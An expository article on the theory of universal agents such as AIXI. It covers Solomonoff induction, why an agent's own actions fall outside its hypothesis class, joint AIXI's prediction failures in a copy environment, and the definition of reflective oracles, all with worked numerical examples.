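# Reflective oracles and universal agents that model their own actions

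## Universal agents and why their own actions fall outside their models

A universal agent is an idealised mathematical agent that starts with no particular knowledge of its surroundings and learns to act well in any surroundings that a computer program could simulate. The best-known one is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Nobody can run AIXI, because it would need unlimited computing power. Theorists study it because it is what *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) describes as the closest thing there is to a definition of optimal learning.

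AIXI's hypotheses cover every computable world, but the process that selects AIXI's own actions is not computable, so none of those hypotheses describes it. This matters for an agent that runs on a computer inside its world, because that computer is one of the things the agent has to learn about. It may not matter much for an agent outside its world. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed the reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that lets a universal agent include its own behaviour among its hypotheses.

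### The loop of actions and percepts

At each time step t, the agent picks an action aₜ from a finite set, and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history before step t is the alternating sequence a₁e₁a₂e₂…aₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁. A policy gives the probability of each next action after each history. The agent's goal is to maximize its total reward, usually with later rewards discounted so that the total stays finite.

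Most work on reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error) assumes that the next percept depends only on the latest percept and action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) drops that assumption, as does the literature on AIXI. The next percept may depend on everything that has happened so far, and a single bad action may do irreparable damage.

### Solomonoff's mixture

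Leave actions aside for a moment and consider prediction alone: symbols arrive one by one, and the task is to give probabilities for the next. Ray Solomonoff's answer, from 1964, starts with a universal Turing machine, which is a machine that can run any program. Feed it fair coin flips in place of a program, and let M(x) be the probability that its output starts with the string x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over the minimal programs p whose output starts with x.

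Coin flips are more likely to produce a short program than a long one, so M gives more weight to simpler explanations. Up to a constant factor, M(x) is a weighted average Σ w(ν)·ν(x) over all the probability assignments ν that programs can generate. The weights are w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. Solomonoff induction uses M to predict the next symbol, giving s probability M(xs)/M(x) after x.

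The division shifts weight toward hypotheses that gave the observed data higher probability. For example, suppose a mixture gives weight 1/2 each to "always 1" and "fair coin". After three 1s, "always 1" contributes 1/2 to the mixture's probability for that sequence and "fair coin" contributes 1/16, so "always 1" now holds 8/9 of the weight, and the mixture gives the next 1 a probability of 17/18.

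M is not quite a probability distribution, because some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another. Suppose a program flips a coin, prints 1 on heads, and loops silently on tails. It gives "1" probability 1/2 and "0" probability 0, and the other half is missing. An assignment that allows such gaps is a semimeasure, meaning that the probabilities of x0 and x1 may add up to less than the probability of x. The mixture includes hypotheses with gaps because no program can list exactly the ones without gaps. A program can list all the semimeasures of this kind, though, and *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (Hutter, 2003) highlights a benefit of this, which is that the mixture over the list is itself on the list.

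How hard is M to compute? Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, use three grades, which matter for everything that follows:

- A function is estimable if a program can compute it to any precision one asks for. The number √2 is an example: ask for ten correct digits and the program delivers them and stops.
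- It is lower semicomputable if a program can approach it from below, without ever being able to tell how far there is still to go. Let f(p) be 1 if program p halts and 0 if it does not. Run p and report 0 until it halts, then report 1. The report never has to come down again, but a 0 is never final.
- It is limit-computable if a program's answers converge on it, possibly moving up and down, without any sign of when they are close. Let g(p, q) be 1 if p halts and q does not. The report may go from 0 to 1 when p halts and back to 0 when q halts, a million years later.

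M is lower semicomputable, since running more programs for longer can only add to the sum, but it is not estimable. The forecast M(xs)/M(x) is harder to compute. As the approximations to M(xs) and M(x) increase, their ratio can rise or fall. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) lists the forecast as limit-computable but not lower semicomputable. The mixture therefore belongs to its own class of hypotheses, but the forecasts obtained by conditioning it do not.

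### From prediction to action

AIXI replaces the sequences with environments. An environment distribution ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) gives the probability of the percepts when the actions come in from outside. It has nothing to say about which actions will come. The only constraint on timing is that a percept cannot depend on later actions. AIXI's universal mixture ξ is the weighted average of all lower semicomputable environments of this form, and AIXI is the policy with the highest expected reward under ξ. For a lifetime of m steps, it picks the action at step t that attains the first maximum in

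max over aₜ, Σ over eₜ, …, max over aₘ, Σ over eₘ, of (rₜ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ).

The formula alternates between averaging over possible observations and rewards and choosing the best action in response, until the end of the agent's life. This makes the agent explore without any extra rule. Suppose a left button gives a reward of 1 in world A and 0 in world B, a right button gives 0.5 in both, and the mixture assigns weight 0.4 to A and 0.6 to B. With one step left, pressing right is better (0.5 against 0.4). With two steps left, pressing left first has an expected total reward of 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, because the agent can switch to right if left gives 0, while pressing right first has an expected total of at most 1.0.

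A joint distribution is a different object: one distribution over whole histories, which predicts actions and percepts alike. Solomonoff's M becomes one as soon as the symbols it predicts are actions and percepts in turn. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, derive an environment distribution from a joint distribution ν by keeping the percept conditionals and throwing the action conditionals away:

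env(ν)(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = ν(e₁ | a₁) · ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · … · ν(eₜ | a₁e₁…aₜ).

In a one-step example, let ν give the pairs (left, 1), (left, 0), (right, 1) and (right, 0) probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.15. The derived environment returns percept 1 with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 after left and 0.05/0.2 = 0.25 after right. This loses the information that ν makes left four times as likely as right. An environment distribution is not a distribution over histories, because its percept probabilities add up to 1 for each action, and so to 2 over both actions. If ν gave right probability 0, the second ratio would be 0/0, so this method requires ν to give every finite history positive probability, which M does.

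One can also go in the opposite direction by combining an environment with any policy. But the conversion does not seem to preserve computability. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the conditionals of a lower semicomputable semimeasure need not be lower semicomputable, which is the ratio problem again.

### What dominance buys

Two notions, realizability and dominance, explain why AIXI's mixture and Solomonoff's learn. A learning problem is realizable if the process that generates the data is one of the learner's hypotheses. A predictor ρ dominates a hypothesis μ if there is a constant w > 0 such that ρ(x) ≥ w·μ(x) for every finite string x. Game theorists call this a grain of truth. A mixture dominates each of its members because the sum Σ w(ν)·ν(x) contains the term w(μ)·μ(x) and the other terms are not negative.

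Suppose then that μ is the true measure and that ρ dominates it with constant w. The standard yardstick for ρ's error is relative entropy, the average under μ of ln(μ/ρ). Over the first n symbols it is

Dₙ = Σ μ(x) · ln(μ(x)/ρ(x)) ≤ Σ μ(x) · ln(1/w) = ln(1/w),

where the sums run over the strings x of length n, and the inequality holds because μ(x)/ρ(x) is never more than 1/w. By the chain rule for logarithms, Dₙ is also the sum over the n steps of the expected relative entropy between μ's forecast for the next symbol and ρ's. None of those terms is negative. The bound does not depend on n. So the errors, added up over all time, come to at most ln(1/w), and ρ's forecasts must converge on the true ones.

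If the shortest program for μ is 20 bits long, then w = 2^(−20) and the expected total relative entropy is at most about 13.9. With binary symbols, a forecast that is off by 0.1 adds at least 0.02 to that total (by Pinsker's inequality, which relates differences in probability to relative entropy). The expected number of steps with an error of at least 0.1 is therefore at most 693, however long the sequence.

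AIXI gets this guarantee for its percepts even though it has no model of its actions. If the agent follows any policy π in the true environment μ, the probability of a history is the product of π's action probabilities and μ's percept probabilities. Replacing μ with ξ leaves the action factors unchanged, so they cancel in the ratio. What remains is at most 1/w, and the rest of the derivation goes through as before. The learner therefore doesn't need to know where the actions come from, as long as it only has to predict percepts on the histories that its own policy produces.

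For a joint distribution, no terms cancel. The learner has to dominate the distribution over whole histories, including the policy, and the bound is guaranteed only if some hypothesis describes the policy correctly.

Part of the guarantee holds without realizability. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, shows that on every individual sequence, a mixture's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of any one member by at most −log w, where w is that member's prior weight. This bound is useful when at least one hypothesis predicts well. If every hypothesis predicts the agent's actions badly, the bound allows the mixture to predict them badly too.

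### The program that does the opposite

A hypothesis class that contains its own predictor may also contain a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. If a predictor always commits to a single next symbol, 0 or 1, a second program can run it on the string so far and print the other symbol, making the predictor wrong at every step. If the predictor is computable, so is the second program. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, adds that the second program is hardly longer than the predictor, so a sensible learner could not ignore its sequence as exotic.

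A predictor that gives probabilities still fails against the spoiler, though less badly. The spoiler now prints whichever symbol the predictor considers less likely. A program cannot always decide whether a computed probability is exactly 1/2, so in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) the spoiler uses an approximation accurate to within 1/8. The predictor therefore never gives more than 5/8 to the symbol that appears, and it loses at least log₂(8/5), about 0.68 bits, at every step. Its total loss is at least 678 bits after a thousand steps and keeps growing, whereas the total loss of a predictor that dominated the spoiler would stay below a fixed bound.

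Hilary Putnam used an argument of this type in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's programme for a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg concludes from it that no predictor can be both computable and reliable on all computable sequences. Solomonoff induction is reliable on all of them but is not computable. The sequence that does the opposite of M's forecasts exists, but no program prints it, so M's guarantee of reliability does not cover it.

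Leike and Hutter applied the trick to AIXI. Suppose a program computed AIXI's policy. Another program could then simulate an environment that runs this policy alongside the agent, gives reward 0 as long as the agent follows it, and gives reward 1 at every step after the first deviation. This environment is computable, so it has some weight w > 0 in AIXI's mixture. AIXI follows its policy and receives only reward 0, so the value it expects from continuing eventually falls below w, on a scale where reward 1 forever has value 1. The value it expects from deviating stays at least w, because the environment has predicted every percept with certainty, which keeps its weight from dropping below w, and deviating in it gives reward 1 forever. AIXI would therefore be choosing the worse action, which contradicts its definition. Hence no program computes AIXI, whichever universal machine defines the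 mixture.

Unlike the hypotheses, an incomputable policy that always settles on one action cannot be lower semicomputable. If it were, one could approximate the probabilities of all actions from below until one of them passed 1/2. That would identify the action, so the policy would be computable. AIXI's policy is therefore outside the class over which AIXI learns. In some worlds its actions may happen to follow a simple pattern, such as pressing the same button for ever, and the history is then computable even though the policy is not, but the theory does not guarantee this.

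How far AIXI falls outside its own hypothesis class depends on the version of AIXI. Ties are one source of difficulty, because it is harder to determine whether two actions have exactly the same value than to determine which is better when they differ. An agent that accepts actions within some small ε of the best avoids this problem. Leike and Hutter show that a version of this relaxed agent is limit-computable if it maximises expected reward in the ordinary sense. This still does not place the agent in the hypothesis class, and for some universal machines its choices could be used to solve the halting problem.

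### A halting oracle moves the problem up a level

One way to make the hypotheses more powerful is to let the hypothesis class consist of all machines with a halting oracle, an imaginary black box that correctly determines whether any given ordinary program halts. These machines can compute any limit-computable function, including M's forecasts and the relaxed AIXI.

The new class contains the old agent. It also contains a machine that defeats the old predictor, M, by using a halting oracle to compute M's forecasts and then printing the less likely symbol. Learning over the new class requires a new mixture, and computing that mixture's forecasts requires knowing which of the new machines stall. As Fallenstein and colleagues stress, a halting oracle answers only questions about machines that do not have one. The new predictor therefore needs a stronger oracle, which again puts the new agent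 outside its own class, and the same step repeats at each level.

Hutter proved that no estimable semimeasure dominates all computable probability measures, and that no limit-computable semimeasure dominates all limit-computable probability measures. The diagonal argument applies to any class of machines in which one machine can run another and flip its answer, not just to ordinary computers. A reflective oracle avoids the hierarchy by answering randomly when any definite answer would make itself false.

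### Agents that are part of their world

AIXI's policy is not among its own hypotheses, but does an agent need it to be? *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game through a screen and buttons, and never has to think about his own brain because it is not in the game. Emmy is part of the world she acts in. An embedded agent, like Emmy, has no clean channels for input and output, is smaller than its environment, can reason about itself and improve itself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything else. AIXI is like Alexei because its environments are computable and it is not, so it is made of what the survey calls "a more powerful sort of stuff".

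The computability gap is only one of these differences, and closing it would not make an agent smaller than its world. But the gap prevents AIXI from representing some ordinary situations. Its hypothesis class excludes worlds that contain a second AIXI or a good simulation of the first, so the convergence guarantee does not cover them. The same is true of a world in which a physical machine produces the agent's actions and obeys the same laws as the percepts. AIXI treats its next action as a free input and has no hypothesis in which anything causes that action.

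An agent like Emmy has to include herself in her model of the world, because what happens next depends partly on what she does and on what others predict she will do. *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of someone trying to draw an accurate map of a road still under construction, while the builders read each draft and deliberately build the road differently to make the map wrong. To prove that an agent's forecasts of its own actions converge on what it really does, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) likewise requires the agent's policy to be in the hypothesis class.

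AIXI need not be read as assuming a computable world, since MIRI grants that the mixture's loss relative to every computable predictor is bounded even if the world is not computable. But we want more from an agent than good predictions relative to a pool of experts. Without realizability, the weights on the hypotheses may oscillate forever and the learner may get causal structure wrong. The existing optimality results for AIXI's actions also all assume realizability.

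The most direct fix is to stop separating the agent from its environment and let Solomonoff's M predict the whole history, including the actions. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Its actions still come from a process outside M's class. Wyeth and Hutter have no useful guarantee about these actions, so they analyse the case in which an adversary picks them.

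## What fails when the agent's actions may be any sequence at all

Theorists have usually assumed that joint AIXI would not work. Wyeth and Hutter looked for a rigorous proof that AIXI fails as an embedded agent, found none, and partly succeeded in supplying one. In an environment that only repeats the agent's last action, some action sequences prevent the universal distribution from converging on the right percept. A small change to the distribution fixes most of this problem. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions.

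### How an action becomes evidence

After a history h and an action a, joint AIXI assigns percept e the probability M(hae)/M(ha). The product of these probabilities is the environment distribution env(M), or the joint mixture. Joint AIXI is the policy with the highest expected reward under env(M).

To see how actions affect the forecasts, write M as a weighted average Σ w(ν)·ν of its hypotheses. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved that M is exactly such an average for suitable weights, and not just up to a constant factor. The forecast for e is then the average of the hypotheses' own forecasts ν(e | ha), with weights

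w(ν | ha) = w(ν) · ν(ha) / M(ha).

Wyeth and Hutter's printed formula for these weights omits the prior weight w(ν), which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* includes. The probability ν(ha) covers the actions in the history as well as the percepts, so a hypothesis gains weight whenever it predicts the agent's actions well, including the action the agent is only now considering.

Suppose there are just two hypotheses, and the percept is simply a reward of 0 or 1:

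- In hypothesis A, with prior weight 1/4, the agent presses left with probability 0.9, and the reward is 1 with probability 0.8 whichever button it presses.
- In hypothesis B, with prior weight 3/4, the agent presses left with probability 0.1, and the reward is 1 with probability 0.2 whichever button it presses.

The mixture gives left a probability of 1/4 × 0.9 + 3/4 × 0.1 = 0.3. After left, A's weight is 0.225/0.3 = 0.75, and the forecast for reward 1 is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. After right, A's weight drops to about 0.04 and the forecast to about 0.22. Joint AIXI would therefore press left, although the buttons do not affect the reward in either hypothesis. (Without the prior weights, the formula would give A and B weights of 3 and 1/3 after left, which do not add up to 1 as weights must.) The forecast from AIXI's kind of mixture does not depend on how likely the actions were, so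 it gives reward 1 a probability of 0.35 after either button.

Wyeth and Hutter classify joint AIXI's rule as a form of evidential decision theory, in which an agent picks the action that would be the best news about the world.

The effect disappears if the prior treats the policy and the environment as independent. Wyeth and Hutter define a mixture over all pairs of a lower semicomputable policy and a lower semicomputable environment, and weight each pair by the product of a policy weight and an environment weight. In the example, this means adding the two missing combinations, such as an agent that prefers left in a world where rewards are rare. Pressing left then raises the weight of the policy that prefers left, but the two environments keep their weights of 1/4 and 3/4, so the forecast stays at 0.35. In general, the sum over pairs factors into a mixture of policies times a mixture of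 environments, and its percept forecasts are those of AIXI's mixture up to a constant factor. The drawback is that this prior has no built-in link between the nature of the agent and the nature of the world, whereas M includes hypotheses with such links.

### Why the actions come from an adversary

M predicts joint AIXI's actions, but joint AIXI does not sample them from M's predictions. If M gives left a probability of 0.9 but right has the higher expected reward, joint AIXI chooses right. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that joint AIXI is not lower semicomputable, so even in a computable environment its history may follow a distribution outside M's class. In that case, the convergence guarantee for joint distributions does not apply.

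Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which a fixed environment generates the percepts but the actions may be any sequence at all. They ask whether the percept forecasts still become accurate.

AIXI's mixture shows that a predictor can pass this test, since its error bound holds for every policy, including one that plays an arbitrary fixed sequence. If the joint mixture learns an environment whatever the actions are, it also learns that environment when joint AIXI chooses them, but a failure on some action sequence matters to joint AIXI only if joint AIXI would take those actions.

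### The copy environment

Wyeth and Hutter test the joint mixture in an environment they describe as the simplest possible. The agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and receives no observations. Its reward equals its action. If it plays 1, 0, 0, 1, the history is 11 00 00 11.

M learns this pattern if the actions are computable, because the whole history is then computable too. It also learns the pattern, with probability 1, if a computable policy chooses the actions at random. But for at least one infinite sequence of actions, M's probability for the correct percept does not converge to 1.

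The theorem is older than joint AIXI. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved it in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011), answering a question Hutter had raised years earlier about whether Solomonoff induction can learn a rule that fixes only some of the symbols in a sequence. They had in mind classification tasks such as handwriting recognition, in which a program receives an image, predicts which character it shows, and is then given the correct answer. The answers may follow a simple rule even if no computable process generates the images. Wyeth and Hutter replaced the images with actions and the answers with percepts.

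The proof uses M's missing probability, the part that belongs to programs that stop printing. For any number n, it builds a string z, starting from the empty string, as the computable approximations to M rise. Whenever the approximation to M(z0) or M(z1) exceeds 2^(−n), the proof appends the other bit to z. Each time, the branch not taken has more than 2^(−n) of M's probability. Since the total is at most 1, this can happen fewer than 2^n times, so z eventually stops growing, and M(z0) + M(z1) is then at most 2 × 2^(−n).

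M(z) is much larger, because a short program can follow the same procedure and print z as it grows. The program needs to contain only n, which takes about 2·log₂ n bits, so M(z) is at least a constant times 1/n². For n = 30, M(z) is at least a constant times 1/900, while M(z0) + M(z1) is at most 2^(−29). Up to a constant factor that does not depend on n, the probability that anything follows z is less than two in a million, so nearly all of M(z) comes from programs that print z and then never print another symbol.

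Lattimore and colleagues join strings of this kind into one infinite sequence, making each new string extreme enough to outweigh the earlier ones. Along this sequence, M's probability that there is a next symbol comes arbitrarily close to 0 again and again.

Suppose the agent takes this sequence of actions in the copy environment. For any program that prints the first few actions and then stalls, a slightly longer program prints each of those actions twice, except the last, which it prints once before stalling. The extra length is constant, so the longer programs' share of the weight is at least a fixed fraction of the original programs' share. At infinitely many steps, therefore, M gives at least a fixed positive probability to no percept ever arriving, which leaves at most the remainder for the correct percept.

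M fails here by keeping a substantial probability on the sequence ending. It does not come to favour the wrong percept, and Lattimore and colleagues note that the probability of the correct one stays above a positive constant. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* interprets missing probability in an environment as a chance that the world ends. On that reading, the joint mixture always assigns some probability to the world ending, however long the world has gone on copying the agent's actions.

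The theorem holds whether M is defined by a universal machine, as in Lattimore and colleagues, or as a weighted average, as in Wyeth and Hutter, because Wood and colleagues proved that the two constructions yield exactly the same set of distributions on nonempty strings. They also found other lower semicomputable semimeasures that dominate the whole class. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, suspect that the failure occurs for only some of these.

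### From weak forecasts to lost dominance

The probability that the joint mixture gives to a whole sequence of percepts is the product of its forecasts, one per step. None of these factors exceeds 1, and on the harmful action sequence infinitely many are at most 1 − δ, so the product goes to 0. If δ is 0.1, a hundred such factors already bring it below 0.00003. The fixed δ matters because infinitely many shortfalls would not bring the product to 0 if they shrank fast enough. With shortfalls of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it would never fall below 1/2.

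The joint mixture therefore does not dominate AIXI's mixture ξ. The copy environment gives probability 1 to percepts that match the actions, and it has some weight w in ξ, so ξ gives those percepts a probability of at least w at every length. If the joint mixture dominated ξ with a constant c, the probability it gives them would never fall below c·w, but it falls to 0. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that ξ does not dominate the joint mixture either, because treating actions as evidence should sometimes help with prediction.

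M dominates every lower semicomputable distribution over histories, including the mixture with independent policies and environments, whose percept forecasts are essentially AIXI's. M's percept forecasts can still be much worse, because dominance only limits its logarithmic loss on actions and percepts taken together. On the harmful sequence, M's loss on percepts exceeds the independent mixture's by a growing amount, so its loss on actions must be lower by at least as much, up to a constant. Better forecasts of its own actions don't help an agent predict what those actions will lead to.

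The joint mixture first averages the hypotheses and then extracts percept forecasts. Wyeth and Hutter point out that one could instead turn each joint hypothesis into an environment first and then average the environments, which avoids the problem. A hypothesis then gains or loses weight only through its percept forecasts. The resulting mixture dominates both AIXI's mixture and the joint mixture, so it learns the copy environment whatever the actions are.

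### What normalisation repairs

Since the failure comes from missing probability, an obvious remedy is to share out that probability among the possible next symbols. Solomonoff's own method does this in proportion to the probabilities they already have:

M̂(s | x) = M(xs) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

If M assigns probability 0.6 to the correct percept, 0.001 to the wrong one and 0.399 to no percept at all, the normalised forecast for the correct percept is 0.6/0.601, or about 0.998. Lattimore and colleagues were surprised that normalisation mattered, because the other results they knew about Solomonoff induction hold with or without it. The normalised forecasts are also no harder to compute, since both they and the unnormalised ones are limit-computable.

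Whatever the actions are, the normalised joint mixture learns to predict every deterministic environment in AIXI's class that never stops producing percepts. Wyeth and Hutter derive this from a theorem by Lattimore and colleagues, which says that if a computable rule fixes the symbols at certain positions and the others may be anything, the normalised forecasts for the fixed symbols converge to 1. The theorem applies because a lower semicomputable environment that always settles on one percept is computable as long as it keeps responding, for the same reason as a policy that always settles on one action. The guarantee covers only the percepts that follow actions actually taken, so the mixture may mispredict the results of actions the agent passes up.

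M's weight on a wrong percept becomes negligible next to its weight on the right one, but the weight on programs that stall does not. The difference is that a computer can detect a wrong percept. Given the rule, one can run any program, wait for its first violation and cut off its output there, which turns the program into a complete description of one finite string. Complete descriptions of the finite strings that begin an infinite sequence have a vanishing share of M's weight, compared with all the programs whose output begins with those strings. A stalled program can't be cut off in this way, because one can never be sure that it won't print something later.

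For fifteen years this proof depended on an unpublished lemma, which Lattimore and colleagues cite as a private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public proof of it. They gave their own proof of convergence for patterns that a program can check, and the first bounds on the errors. If each error is the probability given to the wrong symbol, and each is raised to the same fixed power above 1, the sum of the results is finite. Their bound on that sum is exponential in the length of the program that checks the pattern, and they don't know whether a polynomial bound holds.

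The errors can still add up to infinity, even for repeated bits. Suppose the forecast for the correct percept at step t were t/(t + 1). At step 999 it would be 0.999 and still improving, but the product of all the forecasts so far would be only 1/1000. Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved that there are sequences of repeated bits on which the product goes to 0 after normalisation. But AIXI's mixture gives the same percepts a probability of at least w. Normalisation therefore makes the next-step forecasts converge without restoring dominance.

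By contrast, Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that a mixture of AIXI's type has a total error of at most k·ln 2 plus a constant on a classification rule with a k-bit program, whatever the inputs. They illustrate the difference with someone who predicts sunrises while also receiving a stream of unrelated data and who, for certain streams, may become ever surer that the sun will rise tomorrow and yet expect that it will one day fail to rise. They note that such streams are incomputable, and that no computable process, even a random one, produces one with positive probability.

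### What joint AIXI itself would do

The last point narrows the practical reach of the negative results, because no computable policy would produce the harmful actions, except with probability 0. Joint AIXI's policy is not computable, so it could still take such actions, but nobody has shown that it does. In the copy environment, where action 1 always brings reward 1, it might play 1 forever, and M would then learn the pattern. Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments. They would like a proof that, in every lower semicomputable environment, its forecasts converge quickly on the histories it actually produces, which would match what is known about AIXI.

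Even the positive result excludes most environments, because it requires determinism. Suppose the environment copies the action with probability 0.9 and flips it otherwise. A flipped percept doesn't break this rule, so there is no first violation at which to cut a program off, and the proof fails. Lattimore and colleagues listed the stochastic case as an open problem in 2011, and Wyeth and Hutter think the result is unlikely to extend to it. The problem is still open for the ordinary universal distribution, but *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proves that a predictor built on a reflective oracle learns both deterministic and stochastic rules, whatever the remaining symbols are.

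## Defining an oracle that answers questions about machines that use it

Kusum's predictor relies on an oracle that can answer questions about machines that call the same oracle. Such an oracle cannot always correctly report which bit a machine will output, even if it may report either bit for machines that run forever. In slides from July 2015, Fallenstein and colleagues point out that a machine can ask the oracle about its own output and then return the opposite bit, which makes either report false.

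*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) solves this problem by having the oracle answer questions about probabilities instead of outputs, and by making some of its answers random. *Forum Digest* (Taylor, writing as jessicata, 2015) traces the idea to earlier work by Fallenstein, who had used a truth predicate from logic to let agents predict one another. Christiano suggested using Turing machines instead.

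### Machines and queries

A probabilistic oracle machine is a Turing machine that can also flip coins and send queries to an oracle, which returns a single bit for each query. The bit may be random, so the machine's output can depend on chance in both the coin flips and the oracle's answers. An oracle O is a table that lists, for every possible query, the probability that the answer is 1. The machine receives only the bit, not the probability.

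A query is a question of the form "Does machine T, running on input x with this same oracle, output symbol s with probability above p?", where p is a rational number between 0 and 1. The input is the history so far, and T outputs only the next symbol. *Single-bit reflective oracles are enough* introduced this arrangement. In an earlier version, machines wrote endless streams of bits and the oracle answered questions about how a stream began. Outputting one symbol at a time is enough because the probability of any finite history is the product of its symbols' conditional probabilities.

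A machine can query the oracle about itself. By Kleene's recursion theorem, one can write a program that has access to its own source code and can include that code in a query.

### The conditions on the answers

Write λ(s | x) for the probability that T outputs s on input x when it runs with O. As in any semimeasure, these probabilities may add up to less than 1. In the version that Wyeth and colleagues use, O is reflective if every machine T and input x have a threshold q(s) for each symbol s, such that:

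- the thresholds add up to 1 over all symbols;
- each threshold q(s) is at least λ(s | x);
- the answer to the query about s at p is always 1 if p < q(s), and always 0 if p > q(s);
- if p = q(s), the answer may be 1 with any probability, including 0 and 1.

If T is certain to output some symbol, the probabilities λ(s | x) already add up to 1, so each threshold must equal the true probability. The oracle then answers the question correctly, and it can randomize only when p equals that probability.

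If T may run forever, the thresholds also include the probability that it never outputs a symbol. For the earlier coin-flipping program, which prints 1 on heads and loops silently on tails, the threshold q(1) can be anything from 0.5 to 1, and q(0) is 1 − q(1). If q(1) = 0.65, the oracle always answers 1 to the query about symbol 1 at p = 0.6, although the program outputs 1 only half the time. The thresholds form a probability distribution called the completion of the machine's output, and a machine can find them to any precision by binary search on p.

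The thresholds cannot be required to equal the true probabilities, because a machine that uses the oracle may never output anything. Consider a machine that keeps asking whether it outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and outputs 1 as soon as it gets the answer 0. If the answer 0 had positive probability, the machine would eventually get it and so would be certain to output 1. The oracle would then always have to answer 1, which is a contradiction. So the answer 0 must have probability 0, and the machine runs forever. Its true probability of outputting 1 is 0, but an oracle that had to match this would answer 0, which would make the machine output 1. A reflective oracle can always answer 1, because the conditions allow it to assign to the output 1 the probability that the machine never outputs anything.

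In Fallenstein's first version, as jessicata recounts, the oracle answered 0 to every query about a machine that was not guaranteed to halt with every oracle. *Multibit reflective oracles* replaced this rule with one that fills in the missing probability, which made a version of Solomonoff induction much easier to define.

An agent's history contains two kinds of symbol, actions and percepts, and a machine that should output an action might output a percept. Wyeth and colleagues therefore require the thresholds to add up to 1 over the actions, and separately over the percepts. When a query is about an action, any output that is not an action counts as a failure to halt.

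### A looser version

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses a definition without thresholds. It covers machines that output 0 or 1, and all its queries are about the symbol 1. The oracle must answer 1 if λ(1 | x) > p and 0 if λ(0 | x) > 1 − p. Otherwise it may answer anything.

The two definitions agree about machines that are sure to output a bit, but differ about the coin-flipping program above, for which the looser one allows any answer when p is between 0.5 and 1. The oracle could answer 0 at p = 0.6 and 1 at p = 0.8. Together, those answers would imply that the probability of outputting 1 is both below 0.6 and above 0.8. If the answers in this range are random, a binary search can end at a different point each time, so Leike and colleagues define the completion as the average end point.

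According to Wyeth and colleagues, the looser definition slightly simplifies the proof that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, but it is hard to extend beyond two symbols. They call an oracle that meets the stricter definition a step reflective oracle and credit that definition to the 2015 paper. The conditions printed in that paper are no stricter than those of Leike and colleagues, but the oracle constructed in its appendix has a threshold for every machine. Kusum also adopts the stricter definition, which requires these thresholds, and from here on "reflective oracle" means an oracle that meets it.

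### Three machines that ask about themselves

Each of the following three machines queries the oracle once, asking whether the machine itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and then outputs 0 or 1. Let r be the probability that the oracle answers 1. All three machines are sure to halt, so each machine's threshold for 1 is its true probability of outputting 1.

**The liar** outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer, so it outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If r were above 1/2, the liar would output 1 less than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer 0, making r = 0. If r were below 1/2, the liar would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer 1, making r = 1. Both cases are contradictory, so r must be 1/2. The liar then outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the threshold at which the oracle may answer randomly. Fallenstein and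 colleagues use this example to show that the paradox disappears, and Leike and colleagues note that every reflective oracle must answer this query with r = 1/2.

**The hedger** leans against the answer without fully reversing it. After the answer 1 it outputs 1 with probability 0.2, and after the answer 0 it outputs 1 with probability 0.9. Overall, it outputs 1 with probability

0.2r + 0.9(1 − r) = 0.9 − 0.7r.

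The hedger outputs 1 with probability 0.9 − 0.7r, where r is the probability that the oracle answers 1. If r were 1, the hedger's probability would be 0.2, which is below the threshold of 1/2, so the oracle should have answered 0. If r were 0, it would be 0.9, so the oracle should have answered 1. The oracle must therefore answer randomly, which it can do only if the hedger's probability is exactly 1/2. Solving 0.9 − 0.7r = 0.5 gives r = 4/7, so the oracle answers 1 about 57% of the time.

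Self-reference does not always force the oracle to randomize. Suppose the hedger asked about p = 0.1 instead. The hedger outputs 1 with probability at least 0.2 whatever the answer, so the oracle always answers 1, and the hedger then outputs 1 with probability 0.2.

The echo outputs whatever answer the oracle gives, so it outputs 1 with probability r. If the oracle always answers 1, the echo always outputs 1, so the answer is correct. Always answering 0 is correct for the same reason. The value r = 1/2 also works, because the query is then exactly at the threshold. No other value works. If r were 0.7, for example, the echo would output 1 with probability 0.7, so the oracle would always have to answer 1.

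The conditions therefore allow three different answers about the echo, so more than one reflective oracle satisfies them. The echo's program has a definite output probability only once we fix an oracle.

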